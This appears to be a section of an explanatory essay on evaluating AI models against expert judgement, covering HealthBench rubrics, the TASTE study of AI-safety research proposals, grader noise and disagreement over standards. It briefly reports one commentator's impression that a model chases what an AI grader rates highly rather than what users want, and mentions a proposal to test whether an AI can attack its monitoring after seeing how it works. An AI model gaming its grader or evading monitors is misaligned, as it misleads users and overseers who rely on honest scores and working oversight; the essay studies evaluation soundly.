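GDPval needs new human comparisons for every new model. HealthBench, another OpenAI test, needs physicians mainly at the start. Arora, Wei and colleagues (2025) assembled 5,000 health conversations, and 262 physicians wrote rubrics for judging the next reply. Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points. GPT-4.1 acts as the judge and decides which criteria a reply meets:

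score = points from all criteria met / total of the positive points available

Suppose a man reports chest pain when he climbs stairs. A physician might give a reply 10 points for telling him to seek urgent care, 4 for asking what medicines he takes, and −8 for assuring him that he has only strained a muscle. A reply that only tells him to seek urgent care scores 10 of 14 possible points, or 71%. One that also asks about medicines but adds the false reassurance scores 6 of 14, or 43%.

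The physician has to decide before seeing the reply how much each of these matters. After that, testing another model takes only computing time. But the reply loses no points for recommending a drug that is dangerous with the man's other medicines if the physician did not think to list this danger. A physician reading the reply could object to the drug.

Rubrics can also favour replies that make many points. In OpenAI's tests, leading models from 2024 scored higher than physicians who wrote replies without AI. The physicians may have omitted things patients needed, but a short, sensible reply will also miss many criteria.

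OpenAI checked GPT-4.1's grading on 34 general criteria that several physicians had agreed were important. It scored the model by macro F1, which gives equal weight to accuracy on "met" and "not met", so a grader cannot do well by always giving the more common verdict. GPT-4.1 scored 0.71 out of 1. When OpenAI compared individual physicians with their colleagues in the same way, GPT-4.1 did better than the average physician in five of seven themes.

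This is good evidence that a model can apply such criteria about as consistently as a physician. But it does not cover the tens of thousands of criteria written for particular conversations, or show whether another physician would have chosen the same criteria. If two physicians wrote different rubrics for the man with chest pain, the judge could apply both perfectly and still give the same reply different scores.

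Developers may also train models to score well with a model judge. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, writes that GPT-6.2 Astra seems very good at pursuing "what an AI grader will regard highly", which may not be what the user wanted. This is one commentator's impression, but a fixed rubric would give a model that does this a clear target.

### Ten researchers and 92 pairs of proposals

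Research proposals are harder to judge than finished work because their value depends on experiments nobody has run. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could predict which of two AI safety proposals an experienced researcher would prefer. One proposal was to test whether an AI system could attack its monitoring more successfully after seeing records of how the monitoring worked.

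They made the labels as follows:

1. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, three for each of 45 research questions.
2. Four researchers, from a group of ten, scored each proposal from 1 to 5 and stated their confidence. The ten had between six months and four years of experience in AI safety.
3. The four split into two pairs, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores.
4. Baig and colleagues looked for two proposals that one researcher had scored at least two points apart, with strong confidence after discussion. That researcher's preference became the gold answer.
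5. They allowed each proposal to appear in at most ten comparisons, which reduced the set from 166 to 92.

Researchers had 90 minutes to score 15 proposals alone and another hour to discuss them. The process took about 90 hours of researchers' time, or about an hour for each comparison in the final set. The labels depend heavily on a few people. Baig and colleagues report that one researcher supplied 38 of the 92 gold answers, and the top two together supplied 65.

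To estimate human performance, they used the two researchers who had scored a proposal but had not discussed it with the person behind the gold answer. For each proposal, they picked one of these two scores at random. The preferred proposal had the higher score in 77% of the 85 comparisons without a tie.

If the proposals answered different questions, the two scores could come from different people, and a harsh scorer might reverse the result. When the same outside researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%, but there were only 50 such comparisons.

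The 77% also comes from researchers working under favourable conditions. Before discussion and filtering, two researchers agreed on only 53% of the proposals written for the same question, hardly more than chance. Discussion alone did not raise agreement, which was 49% afterwards. Agreement reached 68% only when judgements were limited to those made with strong confidence after discussion, and rose further when a gap of two points was also required. The researchers in the human estimate had all talked to a colleague, while the models worked alone.

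### What 92 comparisons can show

Fable 5, an Anthropic model, did best of the 19 models tested, with 60%. If a model guesses, the standard error of its score is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 92) = 0.052

so about 95% of guessing models would score between 40% and 60%. Fable 5 is at the edge of this range and everything else is inside it. If 19 models guessed independently, at least one would reach 60% about half the time.

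The spread of the scores fits this too. They average 52%, with a standard deviation of 5.1 percentage points, and pure guessing would give a standard deviation of about 5.2. The ranking of the models therefore means very little. Opus 5 scored 51% when asked to predict a particular researcher's choice. When asked for its own judgement, it scored 62%, as did Haiku 4.5, a smaller and older model.

Some signs suggest that Fable 5 was not guessing. Its score rose from 48% to 60% with more reasoning. When it could see the questions, it was right on 69% of the 74 comparisons between proposals for different questions, but only 31% of the 18 comparisons between proposals for the same question. The instructions told graders not to focus on how well a proposal answered the question, but the models focused on this anyway. Hiding the question raised the accuracy of five leading models on these 18 comparisons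 by an average of 17 percentage points.

People's lead over Fable 5 is less certain than it appears from their scores of 77% and 60%. The comparisons use only 50 different proposals, and four of these appear ten times each. Excluding comparisons that involve those four leaves 52, on which people scored about 70% and Fable 5 scored 62%. The model's score alone has a standard error of about 7 points, so chance could account for this difference.

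The sampling error is too large for scores near 50% to show that the other models judge proposals worse than Fable 5. A score well under 40% would suggest that the model consistently favours something the researchers do not, as Fable 5 seems to have done when given two proposals for the same question.

Measuring a score near 50% to within 3 points would take about 1,070 independent comparisons. At the original rate, that means more than 1,000 hours of researchers' time.

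### What a perfect judge would score

More comparisons reduce sampling error, but they do not remove errors in the labels. If two GDPval graders agree 71% of the time and make mistakes independently, the calculation used for the Open Proof Corpus implies that each is right about 82% of the time:

0.824² + 0.176² = 0.71

The ceiling for a perfect judge, about 95% for competition proofs, is therefore only 82% here.

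The same assumptions give an estimate of the automatic grader's accuracy, *a*. It agrees with an expert when both are right or both are wrong:

0.824 × *a* + 0.176 × (1 − *a*) = 0.657

This gives *a* = 0.74. The automatic grader was 5 points behind the experts in agreement, but it would be about 8 points behind them in accuracy, because noisy labels make the differences between judges look smaller than they are.

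Grading errors also bring models' win rates closer together. If each grader picks the wrong piece of work 17.6% of the time, a model whose work is never better would still win 17.6% of its comparisons. A model whose work is better 30% of the time would appear to win 37%, and one whose work is better 70% of the time would appear to win 63%.

GPT-4o won only 12.5% of its comparisons, which is below the supposed minimum, so graders cannot have been wrong equally often about every model. They probably make fewer mistakes when one piece of work is plainly worse, and Patwardhan and colleagues found higher agreement on weaker models. The 82% is therefore an average over easy and difficult comparisons, and the graders will be less reliable on strong models, whose work is closest to the professional's.

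If TASTE's gold answers and the researchers checking them were equally accurate, their 77% agreement would put the ceiling at about 87%. Unreliable labels don't fully explain Fable 5's low score, though, because it got only 64% right on the 63 comparisons where outside researchers mostly supported the gold answer.

### Mistakes and different standards

Two accountants could both judge carefully, consistently apply a reasonable standard, and still disagree, because one cares most about accuracy and the other about a clear layout. All of the above assumes instead that each comparison has a right answer that graders sometimes miss.

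Suppose graders never make mistakes. On 42% of comparisons everyone prefers the same work, and on the other 58% the profession is evenly divided. Two graders picked at random will agree 0.42 + 0.58 × 0.5 = 71% of the time, exactly as if they had made independent mistakes. What a judge can achieve is quite different:

| | Graders make independent mistakes | Graders have different standards |
|---|---|---|
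| Agreement between two graders | 71% | 71% |
| Highest possible agreement with one grader | 82% | 71% |
| Highest possible agreement with the majority of three | 92% | 71% |

If graders disagree because some make mistakes, adding graders brings the majority closer to the right answer. If they disagree because they apply different standards, the majority on a divided question depends on which graders were asked, and the automatic grader's 66% is already close to the maximum. In that case, an automatic grader could do better only if it were told whose standards to apply.

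The agreement rate cannot distinguish between these explanations, but asking people why they disagree can help. Baig and colleagues recorded the researchers' discussions and had Fable 5 sort 129 disagreements by their main cause:

| Main cause | Share |
|---|---|
| Different expectations, such as how well a technique will work | 23% |
| Different weight on importance, feasibility or novelty | 21% |
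| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% |
| One did not know of relevant earlier work | 9% |
| Both found the text confusing | 6% |
| Unclear how far the proposal answered the question | 5% |
| Other | about 19% |

About a quarter of the disagreements between researchers come from misreading a proposal or not knowing earlier work, mistakes that a colleague can correct. Some come from a difference of standards, because researchers weigh novelty against feasibility differently. In one discussion, one researcher preferred a simple study of whether jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training) leave detectable traces, calling it a necessary first step. The other thought it lacked novelty, and both kept their rankings after discussing it.

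The largest group falls in between. Whether a technique will work is a factual question, so at most one of two opposite predictions is right, but it is premature to call either researcher mistaken until someone has done the research.

The objection therefore has force, but much more for some disagreements than for others. It also affects what evaluators should report. GDPval's win rate still has a clear meaning if standards differ, because it estimates how often a professional from the same pool would prefer the model's work. A gold answer is harder to justify when the profession is divided, and publishing how many experts chose each option would be more honest than declaring one option right.

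When experts disagree, a rubric can set the standard that graders apply. A hospital might reasonably decide that every reply about chest pain must mention urgent care, whatever individual physicians prefer. Graders will then agree more often, but their agreement won't show that the hospital chose the right standard.

### Testing research judgement by results

Evaluators can avoid disagreements between raters by running the research, where possible. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) gave models eight open-ended problems in AI research. Each model designed experiments and interpreted the results, while the same coding agent ran the experiments for all models. At least two human experts had tried each problem, and Sherburn measured how much compute each model's experiments needed to match the best expert's score.

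Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), whereas models' performance on TASTE was hardly distinguishable from guessing. The two tests cover different skills, because Sherburn's problems were fixed in advance, while TASTE's researchers also had to consider whether a problem was worth studying.

In political science, Hall and Myers (2026) similarly found in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* that the newest models designed better studies than those a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to choose better questions.

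Experiments give limited help in choosing research questions, because researchers learn little about the proposals they turn down. In December 2025, Baig and colleagues picked two AI-written proposals from 40 and entered them in a real selection round for Anthropic's research fellowship, without telling the selectors. One ranked 37th of 74 and the other came last, and nobody noticed that a model had written them. The rankings show what the selectors thought of the proposals, but not what the research would have found.
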